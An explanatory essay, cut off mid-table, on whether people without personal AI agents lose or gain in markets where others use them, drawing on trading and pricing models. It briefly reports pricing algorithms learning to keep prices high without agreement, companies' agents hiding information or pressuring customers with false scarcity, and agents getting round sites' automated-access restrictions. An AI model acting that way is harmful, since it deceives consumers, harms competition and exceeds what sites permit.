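# What Happens to People Without AI Agents When Others Have Them

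## What a personal AI agent does, and the market terms needed to judge its effects

A personal AI agent is an AI system that searches, bargains, buys or trades for one person with little supervision. Meta and OpenAI each launched one in September 2026. Most people still act for themselves, and economists and AI researchers disagree about whether these people pay more, get less or miss out in markets where others use agents. The longest record on this question comes from financial exchanges, where fast automated traders have dealt with slower people for two decades, so some of the terms here are financial.

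Suppose Ana and Ben buy the same television from the same store for $1,200, and three weeks later the store cuts the price to $900. Ana has no agent and never finds out. Ben's agent keeps checking the price after the sale. It finds the cut, reads the store's price-match policy and prepares a refund claim. Ben approves the claim and gets $300 back. The $300 refund is an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a December 2026 announcement about the company's agents, which it calls dots. Ana has now paid $300 more than Ben, but she would have paid the same $1,200 if he had never had an agent.

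### What the products do, and who has them

Meta has launched an AI agent, Muse, for adults in the United States. It can open a browser, fill out forms, book travel and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). It can also order groceries and call customer service (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). Muse is free. Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026), so it will earn money when users buy something but not when they save money.

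Dots cost money, and they reached the $20-a-month Plus plan only in December, according to Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026). OpenAI advertises that they can catch a jump in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or watch several websites for an apartment within budget. Since November, some can also make purchases. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). At launch, this worked only for US subscribers to the Pro plan. Trading requires little more, since an agent that can fill out a form in a browser can fill out an order at a broker, if the broker's site allows agents. Many sites do not. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How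 Wide to Open the Door* (2026), so Ben may have to shop there himself, as Ana does.

Visa (2026) tested how well 22 AI models shop by running each through 15 simulated buying tasks, three times per task. In one task, a customer wants a television but mentions only a relative's favourite brand and a store membership. The model has to ask questions to learn the customer's budget and that the television must suit gaming and a particular video format. To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement and then either buy something suitable or correctly decline to buy. The models passed 57.2% of runs overall, and the best model passed 82.2%. In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the model still bought something. Visa has not yet tested checkout and payment. In TechRadar's *I challenged Meta's Muse AI to find me $1,000*, the reviewer set out to save that amount, a figure from Meta's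 chief AI officer, and saved $35.

It is hard to count the people who have agents because most surveys ask about chatbots, which answer questions but do not act for the user. About half of US adults ever use a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, from February 2026. In May, Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% had used a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in the past week. That gap is probably too wide to come from three months of growth alone, so differences in survey methods must account for some of it.

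Far fewer people use agents proper. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Even if all the accounts were American, that would be under 4% of American adults, and accounts overstate use. Just over 3 million people prompted the agent at least once a week, according to Meta's internal data from the weeks after launch, reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that 30% of US users were still using Muse after seven days, as reported in EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Dots come only with paid ChatGPT plans. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September and 1.2 billion weekly users in November, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet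 lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), so roughly eleven in twelve users could not have had a Dot.

Surveys disagree about how many people shop with AI. In Search Engine Land's *New data*, 77% of 1,009 US consumers had used AI to help with a purchase in the past six months. In EMARKETER's *Most digital shoppers still aren't sold on AI shopping*, 47.1% of US digital shoppers had never done so and were not interested. These shares total well over 100%, so the surveys must have used very different samples or questions. Web traffic is more reliable evidence. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites a Bain & Company analysis in which AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of visits to retailers' sites. In consumer markets, then, nearly everyone still lacks an agent, so there is little direct evidence of how agents affect people without them.

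Some people without AI agents have chosen not to use them. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reported a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, up from 49% a year before. Of those who did not plan to, 42% gave personal or ethical reasons and 26% distrusted AI recommendations. The survey measured intentions, so it doesn't show whether people actually use AI less. Privacy is another reason to go without an agent. *AI agents can save you money* (Bisaha, 2026) reported that getting the most out of one means giving technology companies more personal data.

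Higher-income households are also more likely to use AI. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports Census Bureau figures from June 2025 showing that someone had recently used AI in 40.2% of households with incomes under $25,000 and in 76.7% of those with incomes of $150,000 or more. If the use of agents follows the same pattern as the use of AI in general, people without agents will be poorer than average.

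### Having an agent, having a good one, having many

People can differ in whether they have an agent, how good their agents are and how many they have. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) calls these dimensions availability, quality and quantity, and uses its title phrase for the disparities in power and outcomes that may arise from them.

An agent is available to a person if it is offered in their country and they are able to use it. Whether it is offered depends on what companies sell there, what the law permits and whether the infrastructure exists. Muse, for example, was not offered outside the US at launch. Whether a person can use an agent depends on its price, its languages and the skill it demands. Sharp and colleagues note that access to an AI model is not yet access to a working agent, so the chatbot figures above are weak evidence of who has one. They also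 distinguish people who face a barrier from people who decline to use an agent. Both groups enter the market without one, but a subsidy would help only those who face a barrier.

An agent's quality covers its reasoning and knowledge, speed, reliability, access to outside tools and data, and disposition. An aggressive agent, for example, may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. On their account, reasoning and access to tools probably matter most for inequality. Paying more already buys some quality. In Visa's test, the five models with the highest cost per run passed 67.1% of runs, and the five cheapest passed 50.2%. The expensive models still failed about a third of the time.

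Quantity is the number of agents a person can run at once. Ten agents can search ten places in parallel, and several mediocre ones may together outperform a single better one, especially if they differ, since the outputs of similar agents overlap and the extra ones add little. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that OpenAI plans to let users control several dots. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* that the company introduced a $500 monthly plan on the day it launched them. Ben, with one agent on a $20 plan, may himself be the weaker party in some markets.

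Sharp and colleagues think these gaps differ from the older gap in internet access because agents act on people's behalf and compete directly with each other. They do not conclude that inequality must grow, since cheap agents could give poorer people help that only paid experts provided before.

### A small order book

Stock exchanges keep an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell, and match orders one at a time as they arrive. Here is a very short one for a single company's shares:

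| Offer | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.05 | 200 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 100 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 100 |
| Buy | $9.95 | 300 |

A trader who posts one of these standing offers is a maker, and a trader who accepts one is a taker. Suppose Ana wants 100 shares now and takes the offer at $10.02. The spread is the gap between the best price to buy at, $10.02, and the best price to sell at, $9.98. This 4-cent spread is a cost to anyone who trades at once. If Ana sold her shares straight back at $9.98, she would lose $4. Traders usually measure such costs in basis points, which are hundredths of one per cent. One basis point of $10 is a tenth of a cent, so the spread is 40 basis points, and Ana paid 20 basis points above the midpoint of $10.00.

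Suppose one firm posted both the $10.02 offer to sell and the $9.98 offer to buy. A firm that does this is called a market maker, and it earns the difference between the two prices. If it sells 100 shares to Ana and buys 100 from the next person who wants to sell, it earns $4.

Now news arrives that makes the shares worth $10.10. A trader who has already read it accepts the $10.02 offer before the firm withdraws it, and gains 8 cents a share at the firm's expense. This kind of loss is adverse selection: the maker deals with someone who knows more or reacts sooner, and who accepts the offer precisely when it is wrong. (When the trader's only edge is reaction time, the practice is latency arbitrage, or sniping.)

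The maker has to recover that money from ordinary takers. Suppose it has no other costs, news always moves the value by 10 cents, up or down, and one taker in five has seen the news. If half the spread is 2 cents, the maker earns 2 cents a share from each of the four ordinary takers and loses 8 cents a share to the informed one, so it breaks even. More generally, if *h* is half the spread, *J* is the size of the move and *p* is the informed share of takers, the maker breaks even when (1 − *p*)*h* = *p*(*J* − *h*), which simplifies to *h* = *pJ*. If one taker in four is informed, *h* rises to 2.5 cents and Ana pays $10.025. If one in ten is informed, *h* falls to 1 cent and she pays $10.01.

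So Ana's price depends on traders she never deals with. Better machines let takers accept more of the makers' wrong offers, which raises her price, but they also help makers withdraw those offers in time, which can lower it. Much of the argument about fast trading is over which effect is larger.

### How someone else's agent can hurt

Speed is the most straightforward route. It matters when only the first to act can get something, as with the wrong offer at $10.02 or a single cheap apartment. In financial markets, high-frequency trading firms specialize in speed, using computers that send and cancel orders within thousandths or millionths of a second. Speed hardly matters for Ana's television, since the store has plenty.

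An agent can also be more skilled than a person, or just never get tired. Ana and Ben both had a month to call their internet company and complain about the bill. Ben's agent called for him, but Ana, who has no agent, didn't call because other things mattered more to her. If the company expects most customers not to call, it can afford to lower the price for the few who do. It may no longer be able to afford this when a third of its customers have agents, and it then has to decide which customers' prices to change.

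Sellers may see a customer without an agent as easy to overcharge. Economists call it price discrimination when a seller charges different customers different prices for the same thing. A seller has reason to offer Ben a low price if it knows his agent has checked every rival, but it doesn't have that reason with Ana. To charge them differently, the seller must be able to tell which customers are using agents, and the payment system may help. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), purchases through the wallet will only work if websites avoid blocking agents by accident and payment and risk systems recognise legitimate purchases by agents.

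These routes need different remedies. Delaying every order by a fraction of a second would reduce an advantage in speed, but it would not help Ana on the phone with her internet company.

### Worse off, or only behind

In the television example, Ana falls behind Ben when he gets his $300, but she is no poorer than she would have been in a world without agents. This is a relative loss. If the store then faces so many refund claims that it raises its opening price to $1,250, the next buyer without an agent pays $50 more than before, which is an absolute loss. If the store instead opens at $1,100 for everyone because it knows that agents compare prices, and still refunds those who claim, the buyer without an agent pays $100 less than before but may still pay more than Ben.

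People who argue about agents often make different comparisons. Some compare Ana with Ben, while others compare Ana's price today with her price in a market without agents, and both can be right about the same store. Evidence that agent owners get better deals shows only that others fall behind them. Showing that agents make the others pay more requires knowing what they would have paid if nobody had an agent, which is much harder to observe.

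The distinction no longer holds when the thing on sale is scarce. If there is only one apartment and Ben's agent applies first, Ana falls behind by just one place in the queue, but that leaves her without an apartment.

Views on what happens to people like Ana fall broadly into three groups. The first is that they lose, because agents take the best offers and bargain better, and sellers then recover the money from people without agents. The second is that they gain too, because agents force sellers and market makers to compete, which lowers prices and narrows spreads for everyone. The third is that the outcome depends on the market's rules, which determine whether a seller may charge Ana more than Ben, and whether an exchange fills the fastest order first or runs a batch auction, collecting orders for a short interval and filling them together at one price.

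## The case that people without agents will lose

This view is older than AI agents. In the 1980s, economists worked out how a few well-informed traders raise costs for everyone else. Research on high-frequency trading later showed that the same thing can happen when all traders have the same information but some act on it first.

### Paying for what others know

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, modelled a market maker who cannot tell which customers know more than it does. Customers arrive anonymously, one at a time, and each can buy or sell one share. Some know what the share is really worth, while others have no special knowledge and trade for reasons such as a promotion or a lost job. Competition holds the market maker's expected profit to zero, so the spread between its buying and selling prices just covers its losses to informed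 customers.

In their example, a share will be worth either $1 or $11 with equal odds, so $6 is a fair price for anyone who doesn't know which. Suppose 10% of customers do know, and the rest trade whatever the price. The market maker then breaks even by selling at $6.50 and buying at $5.50. If 20% know, it has to sell at $7 and buy at $5 to break even. The rule from the small order book, *h* = *pJ*, gives the same prices, with *p* at 10% or 20% and *J* at $5.

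Glosten and Milgrom note that the informed traders may just be people who are good at processing public information, without any inside information. An agent that reads every company announcement as it comes out would fit that description. On this argument, each new agent of that kind raises *p*, which widens the spread that people without agents pay.

They may also lose the chance to trade at all. If ordinary customers can refuse a bad price, some leave as the spread widens. Informed traders then make up a larger share of those who stay, so the market maker has to widen the spread again. If there are too many informed traders, or they know too much, the market maker can't break even at any price. Trading then stops until the informed traders leave or their information gets out some other way.

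One result in the same paper complicates the pessimists' case. Informed traders reveal what they know by trading. Doubling their share from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the spread at first, but prices then absorb nearly all the information in a quarter of the time, after which the spread is close to zero. An ordinary customer who trades early pays more, but one who trades at a random moment over the whole period pays about half as much on average, as long as there is enough trading for prices to absorb the information in both cases.

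### Sniping on news that everyone sees

That relief depends on a single secret leaking out. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) modeled a market where all the news is public and showed that fast traders can still impose a cost on everyone else.

Several equally fast trading firms watch one share. One acts as market maker, offering to sell at *h* pence above the share's value and buy at *h* pence below it. Investors arrive at rate *a*, each wanting to buy or sell one share, and each pays the market maker *h* pence. News arrives at rate *b* and moves the value up or down by *J* pence, where *J* is greater than *h*.

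All *N* firms see the news at the same instant. The market maker sends a message to withdraw its out-of-date offer, and the other firms send orders to accept it. The messages reach the exchange almost together, but the exchange handles them one at a time, so the market maker's withdrawal comes first only one time in *N*. Otherwise a rival snipes the offer and gains *J* − *h* at the market maker's expense.

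Any firm can choose to snipe instead of making the market, so the spread has to leave both jobs equally profitable. The market maker earns *a*·*h* from investors and loses *b*·(*J* − *h*)·(*N* − 1)/*N* to snipers. Each sniper earns *b*·(*J* − *h*)/*N*. Setting the two profits equal gives

*a*·*h* = *b*·(*J* − *h*), or *h* = *bJ*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose 10 investors and one piece of news arrive each minute, and the news moves the value by 5 pence. Then 10*h* = 5 − *h*, so *h* is 5/11, or about 0.45 pence. The investors together pay about 4.55 pence a minute, and the winner of each race takes the same amount. The formula *h* = *pJ* still holds, with *J* equal to 5 pence and *p* equal to 1/11 because one taker in eleven is a sniper, but this sniper knows nothing that the market maker doesn't.

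*N* has dropped out of the equation, so more competition among fast firms doesn't narrow the spread. Faster equipment doesn't either, because somebody still has to arrive first. An investor who never races still pays 0.45 pence per share. The model has no other trading costs, so without sniping, competition would push *h* down to zero. The market also never settles down as it does in Glosten and Milgrom's model, because every new piece of news starts another race.

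Real races follow this pattern closely. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) describe how, when the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago, firms around the world rush to accept out-of-date offers in every fund that tracks the index. They estimate the cost on the London Stock Exchange at about half a basis point of the value traded, so the sums per trade are much smaller than in the worked example.

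Now suppose Ana acts as the market maker by hand. She can never withdraw an offer in time, so snipers win every race and she loses about 4.55 pence each time. But Aquilina and colleagues show that in this model a slow trader who posts offers at this same spread breaks even, because for every snipe that costs her 4.55 pence, ten investors pay her 0.45 pence each. A fast firm in her place would win some of the races and make a profit of about 0.9 pence a minute with five firms.

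That holds only if she knows to charge the full 0.45 pence. If she plans only for ordinary buyers and sellers, she might post her offers just 0.2 pence from the share's value. She would then earn 2 pence a minute from investors and lose 4.8 pence to snipers.

### A second-hand camera

Many people who never post offers on a stock exchange do sell things online. Suppose Ana lists a used camera at a fair price of $300 on a site where anyone can buy it immediately. She checks the listing once a day. The manufacturer then announces that it will stop making the camera, and similar ones start selling for $360.

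If nobody has an agent and one bargain hunter also checks the site once a day, at a random time, he gets to the listing before Ana half the time, and news of this kind costs her $30 on average. Agents that watch the site constantly would get there first almost every time, raising her average loss to nearly $60. If the news is bad and the camera's value falls to $240, the agents don't buy it, so she has no gain to offset the loss.

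Agents make less difference when a listing already attracts many buyers. If ten bargain hunters each looked once a day, one of them would beat Ana to it ten times in eleven, even without AI. People who sell things that few buyers used to watch have the most to lose from agents.

Sniping requires public news, a price that stays the same until the seller changes it, and a site that sells to the first buyer. The camera listing meets these conditions, and so does a spare room on a site with instant booking. If a band announces a concert nearby, an agent can book the room at the old price while its owner is at work.

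Other parts of the model fit private sales badly. An offer on an exchange is binding, but many private sellers only invite messages, and a seller who gets six in five minutes can guess that the price is too low. Shares in a company are also identical and easy to resell, while someone who snipes a camera has to allow for scratches, postage and fees, so a $10 rise in its value probably wouldn't attract snipers.

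Agents may also have trouble reaching the listing. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that eBay's terms of service restrict automated access. They add that users can now get around many technical barriers by letting an agent control a browser where they are already logged in.

The biggest difference is who bears the loss. A market maker recovers it from thousands of later customers. Ana is selling one camera, so she bears it herself unless she asks a higher price and accepts a slower sale. A dealer with many cameras is closer to the model, but could be worse off than a market maker in shares because ordinary buyers are scarcer. With four ordinary buyers for every $60 jump, the formula gives *h* = $60/5, so the dealer would have to charge $12 above a camera's value to break even. With ten buyers per jump, the markup would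 be about $5.50. In that market, people who never snipe or list anything also bear the cost.

A dealer who could recognize the snipers would not need to charge everyone more. But once sellers can tell customers apart, they could charge people without agents more, just as some insurers charge a loyalty penalty to customers who never switch.

### When everyone buys speed

If slow traders lose, each of them has a reason to become fast. Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2015) found in *Equilibrium Fast Trading* that traders then spend too much on speed. When deciding whether to pay for a fast connection, each trader considers the profit it will bring but ignores the harm to others, who become more likely to trade with someone who has already seen the news.

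In a simple example, Ana and Ben trade in the same market, and each gains 10 if both are slow. Speed costs 3 and lets a fast trader take 5 from a slow one.

| | Ben stays slow | Ben buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana stays slow** | Ana 10, Ben 10 | Ana 5, Ben 12 |
| **Ana buys speed** | Ana 12, Ben 5 | Ana 7, Ben 7 |

Ana does better by buying speed whether Ben stays slow (12 against 10) or buys it too (7 against 5). The same is true for Ben, so both buy it and end up with 7 each, having spent 6 between them without either getting ahead.

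The reward for speed sometimes depends on how many others have it. *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2012, conference slides) describes conditions in which a market with no fast traders and a market with only fast traders are both stable. This can happen when fast trading drives slow traders out of the market, because each new fast trader then hurts the slow more than the fast. If each 12 in the table were a 9, Ana would stay slow as long as Ben did, since 9 is less than 10, but she would buy speed once he did. In such a market, traders may invest in speed mainly because they expect others to.

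The amounts can be large. The slides mention a planned $300 million cable between New York and London that would cut the round trip for data from 64.8 milliseconds to 59.6. Only a handful of trading firms would have access to it.

In the table, speed only moves money from one trader to another, which understates its value. In the full model, fast traders are also more likely to find someone to trade with, and those trades benefit both sides. *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, in an early draft (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2011), therefore concludes that the best amount of fast trading is often more than none, though less than traders choose for themselves. The same distinction applies to personal agents. An agent that finds Ana an apartment she would never have seen helps both her and the landlord. If it only submits her application a second before Ben's, she gains at Ben's expense and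 the landlord gains nothing.

The draft also explains who stays slow. Fast technology has a fixed cost, which a large institution can spread over many trades and a small one can't. Below a certain size it doesn't pay, so small institutions stay slow, bear most of the adverse selection and may leave the market. An agent subscription works in much the same way. At $20 a month it costs $240 a year, so if it saves its owner 2% on purchases, it pays for itself only if those purchases exceed $12,000 a year. Free agents remove this threshold, but better ones may still have a price that only heavy spenders earn back.

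AI agents have already set off one arms race, between websites and the developers of agents. Pattison and colleagues describe how websites put up barriers against automated visitors, developers find ways around them, and both sides waste resources. The barriers include checks that a visitor is human. People without agents have to pass these checks too, so the race burdens them even though they aren't part of it.

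### Who holds this view now

Sharp and colleagues come close to saying that people without agents will lose, but they present this only as a risk. They argue that a gap in capability between agents could directly leave the weaker party worse off, such as a consumer dealing with a company or a small company dealing with a larger one. Companies' agents could also hide information or pressure customers by claiming that products are scarce, on a scale no human sales team could match. If governments design public services around agents, citizens without one may be at a disadvantage, and richer people may use premium agents to get better results from healthcare and the courts.

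Most of this concerns skill and persistence and has little to do with speed, so the formula for sniping doesn't show how large the effects would be. Experiments in which agents bargain are more relevant.

In finance, the most quotable version of this argument is the line "The market is rigged", from Michael Lewis's *Flash Boys* (2014). Aquilina and colleagues cite it but make a narrower claim. They accept that replacing human dealers with computers has made trading cheaper overall. When they liken sniping to a tax on investors, they are comparing today's exchanges with equally computerized ones that have no race, not with the trading floors of the 1990s.

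## The case that people without agents will gain too

Automated market makers can offer narrower spreads than human dealers, and some economists and AI companies expect agents to make ordinary buying and selling cheaper too. The best argument for this, which predates AI, is that shoppers who compare prices push stores to charge less. If a store charges everyone the same price, shoppers who never compare also pay less.

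### What the optimists expect

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from transaction costs, the time and money people spend finding a seller, agreeing on terms and checking that the other side delivers. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that these costs shape how firms and markets organize. Agents could do much of this work for very little. They could start bargaining over a summer rental a year and a half ahead and keep many negotiations open at once, since no person has to sit through them.

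Shahidi and colleagues see some of the best prospects where companies profit from customers' mistakes. Many people, for example, pick a phone contract that doesn't suit how much they use their phone. If agents stop enough customers from doing this, a phone company has less reason to design contracts around the mistake, and someone without an agent may find a better one. Agents would also send more business to better products, so producers would have more reason to improve what they sell. But Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect open, noting that many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, and it largely didn't.

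OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), a paper addressed to G20 ministers, focuses more on producing than shopping. It argues that agents let people start businesses without first hiring staff or raising much money, and that some of these businesses could serve markets too specialized for a large firm. Their customers would benefit even without agents of their own. OpenAI concedes that established firms might capture most of the gains. In June 2026, the top tenth of its business customers by AI use generated 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January.

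Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the most ambitious proposal. Agents would settle disputes that now go to governments, such as whether a diesel truck may drive down a residential street. The residents' agents would name a price for putting up with the fumes, and the truck's agent would either pay it or take another route.

Neighbors without agents could gain or lose from this. Suppose a detour costs the truck $5, and each of ten households would accept $1 to put up with the fumes. If six households have agents, they ask for $6 in total, so the truck takes the detour and the other four get clean air too. If only four have agents, the truck pays them $4 and drives through, and the other six get the fumes but no money. Krier accepts that unequal access could be a problem at first, and suggests that governments or charities pay for basic agents, much as the state pays for public defenders.

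Some of these authors have a commercial interest. OpenAI sells agents and would gain if governments paid for more people to have them. Krier works for Google DeepMind, whose parent company also offers agents, though he writes in a personal capacity. Fradkin, who wrote *The Coasean Singularity?* with four others, works for Amazon, which blocks outside agents. Obadia (2026), writing for ARIA, a British government research funder that doesn't sell agents, makes a similar case about transaction costs. His view is not entirely independent, since Krier thanks him for comments on Krier's essay.

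### How careful shoppers lower prices for careless ones

*A Model of Sales* (Varian, 1980) offers an explanation for why stores keep putting things on sale. Some shoppers in the model know every store's price and buy from the cheapest. The rest pick a store at random and buy if the price is no more than they are willing to pay. A store would like to charge the first group less than the second, but it has to post one price for everybody. So it varies that price at random, sometimes charging a lot and sometimes holding a sale.

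Suppose two stores sell the same kettle. It costs them $10, and nobody will pay more than $20. Of 100 shoppers, 20 compare prices and the other 80 split evenly between the stores. A store that charges $20 sells only to its own 40 shoppers and makes a $400 profit. If it has the lower price, it also gets the 20 who compare, for a total of 60 sales. It won't charge less than $16.67, the price at which 60 sales make the same $400. If both stores charged the same price, either could win all 20 comparing shoppers by charging a cent less, so each keeps varying its price between $16.67 and $20.

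Every price in that range has to earn a store the same $400 on average, or it would stop using the less profitable ones. At $18 it makes $8 a sale and needs 50 customers, which means its own 40 and, on average, half of those who compare. The other store must therefore charge more than $18 half the time. In general, if σ is the share of shoppers who compare and *F*(*p*) is the chance that a store charges less than *p*, then

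(*p* − 10) · [(1 − σ)/2 + σ(1 − *F*(*p*))] = 10 · (1 − σ)/2.

People who don't compare pay the average posted price, which works out at

10 + 10 · (1 − σ)/(2σ) · ln[(1 + σ)/(1 − σ)].

People who compare pay the lower of the two stores' prices. The table gives both averages, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Share who compare | Price if you don't compare | Price if you compare | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
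| 5% | $19.51 | $19.35 | $0.16 |
| 20% | $18.11 | $17.56 | $0.55 |
| 50% | $15.49 | $14.51 | $0.99 |
| 80% | $12.75 | $11.81 | $0.93 |
| 95% | $10.96 | $10.48 | $0.49 |

Suppose Ana never compares prices, and agents raise the share of shoppers who do from 20% to 80%. She now pays $5.36 less for the kettle. Ben, who compares prices, pays $5.75 less, so Ana gains but falls further behind him. The gap between what they pay peaks at about $1.04, when 64% of shoppers compare, and shrinks as more do.

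The first few agents do little for Ana. If nobody compared prices, both stores would charge $20, and she would save only 49 cents once 5% of shoppers did. But many people already compare prices without AI, so in most markets agents would add to a share larger than 5%.

*An experimental study of price dispersion* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2006) tested the theory with people as sellers and computers as buyers. As predicted, a larger share of informed buyers lowered prices for all buyers.

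### Leaving the comparing to others

Ana's saving depends on other people comparing prices. Armstrong (2015), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, works out how many would do so if comparing took time or effort. In the kettle example, suppose it takes 50 cents' worth of time. If fewer than about 18% of shoppers compare, doing so saves them less than 50 cents, so they stop and the price climbs back to $20. Above 18%, comparing saves more than 50 cents, so more people do it, until about 95% do. Everyone then spends about $11, including the 50 cents' worth of time for those who compare.

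If comparing prices costs a shopper more than $1.04, it is never worthwhile, and sellers charge everyone $20. An agent that cuts that cost to 50 cents could lower the price to about $11, even for people without agents, provided enough shoppers start using agents to pass the 18% threshold.

A price cap meant to protect people like Ana could make everyone pay more than before. If the law capped the price at $12.50, comparing stores would save at most 26 cents. Nobody would spend 50 cents to save 26, so both stores would charge $12.50. The cap would not have this effect if agents compared prices for free.

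### Where the argument breaks down

Ana gains only because the store has to charge her the same price as Ben. If it could tell which customers compare prices, it would charge her $20 and compete for Ben's business at close to $10, no matter how many other people had agents.

More stores can also make her worse off. When 80% of shoppers compare prices, the others pay an average of $12.75 with two stores, $13.72 with three and $15.09 with five. Those who compare pay $11.81, $11.57 and $11.23. With five stores, each store has to undercut four rivals to win any comparing shoppers, so it more often charges a high price to the customers it will get anyway. Morgan and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiment. This is a problem for OpenAI's argument, because the new businesses it hopes for could raise prices for people who don't compare. But, as Armstrong notes, a wider price gap gives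 more people a reason to compare, which could leave everyone better off.

The kettles in the example are identical, but real offers are often hard to compare. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2017) ran an experiment in which firms chose both their prices and how to present their products. When firms were well informed about what their competitors were doing, they kept prices high and presented their products differently from one another. More price-conscious customers did not bring prices down. Agents may be better than people at comparing such offers, but Shahidi and colleagues think firms may respond by hiding prices in more sophisticated ways.

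Careful customers can even raise prices for careless ones. Suppose a rental car costs the company $100 to provide, and careless customers leave a box ticked for $20 of insurance that never pays out. If 80% of customers are careless, the company collects an average of $16 per customer from the insurance, and competition pushes the rental price down to $84, so careless customers pay $104 in total. If agents untick the box for most people and only 20% of customers still buy the insurance, the rental price rises to $96 and those customers pay $116. Armstrong calls this a ripoff externality, because careless customers subsidize the low price that careful customers pay.

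The argument also assumes that stores try to undercut each other. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect agents to increase competition by making it easier to search, but they also describe experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. They cite evidence that this has happened at German gas stations.

Finally, an agent puts pressure on stores only if it looks for the best deal. A retailer's own agent may steer Ben to what the retailer wants to sell, or never show him a rival's price. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, LaMontagne reports Shahidi's view that shoppers could end up using either retailers' agents or their own, depending on what companies build and which kinds of access regulators protect.

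### What price-comparison sites did for people who didn't use them

Price-comparison websites are the closest precedent, and the evidence on them is mixed. In *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, Brown and Goolsbee (2000) studied term life insurance. From about 1996, websites let people see dozens of quotes in seconds, though nearly everyone still bought the policy offline. Brown and Goolsbee used characteristics such as age, state and occupation to match records of policies sold between 1992 and 1997 with a survey of internet use.

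Prices fell faster for groups that went online faster, and the growth of the internet cut term life prices by 8 to 15% overall. The comparison sites seem to have been responsible, since internet use had no such effect before they existed, or on whole life insurance, which they didn't cover. Price differences within a group first grew and then shrank, much like the gap in the kettle example.

Brown and Goolsbee didn't know which buyers had used the sites, so they could not measure how much the other buyers gained. A rough calculation suggests that they did gain. About 39% of people were online in 1997, and by 1999 only about 5% of internet users had ever researched life insurance online, so perhaps 2% of people had used the sites. If the share was the same among people buying policies, even giving the users free insurance would have cut the average price by only about 2%. But people who are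 about to buy insurance are much more likely to research it, so the share among buyers must have been higher, and the users' own savings could explain more of the fall in the average price.

Air travel offers a more direct test, because the records show who bought online. *Airline Pricing, Price Dispersion, and Ticket Characteristics on and off the Internet* (Sengupta and Wiggins, 2014) found that online buyers paid about 11% less than offline buyers for comparable tickets, apparently because they shopped more efficiently. It found no support for the idea that more internet shopping lowered fares generally, although an earlier draft had found that when the online share of tickets on a route rose by 10%, average prices fell by 5%, mostly because offline tickets got cheaper.

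Neither study settles whether people without agents will gain. Life insurance prices fell across whole groups, but some people in those groups had used the sites. The airline study separated online buyers from other buyers and found a benefit only for those who bought online.

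## The case that trading rules decide who loses, and the evidence on batch auctions

Economists who design markets argue that the same agents can do a lot of harm to other people under one set of rules and very little under another. For example, snipers profit because exchanges fill orders one at a time, and careful shoppers help careless ones only if a store has to charge everybody the same price. For financial exchanges, the rule change these economists discuss most is the batch auction, but the principle is easier to see in school admissions.

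### Choosing a school in Boston

From 1999 to 2005, Boston assigned more than 75,000 students to public schools by a method now called the Boston mechanism. Each family ranked the schools it wanted. In the first round, each school considered only the children who had ranked it first, and admitted them in order of priority until it was full. Children who weren't admitted were then considered for any places left at their second choice, then their third, and so on. A child could therefore lose a place at her second-choice school to someone with lower priority who had ranked it first.

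Families could therefore do better by ranking schools strategically. A group of about 180 parents met before admissions each year and advised members to put a less popular school first, or to pair a popular first choice with a safe second one. Other families listed the schools they liked. Pathak and Sönmez (2008) report in *Leveling the Playing Field* that nearly 20% of students put two oversubscribed schools at the top of their lists, and that 27% of those students got no school they had listed. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues showed that many unassigned students could have got one of their listed schools with a different strategy.

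Here is an example adapted from Pathak and Sönmez. Three schools, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have one place each.

| Family | Real preferences | Priority at Ash | Priority at Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ash, Birch, Cedar | 3rd | 1st |
| Ben | Birch, Ash, Cedar | 2nd | 3rd |
| Carla | Birch, Cedar, Ash | 1st | 2nd |

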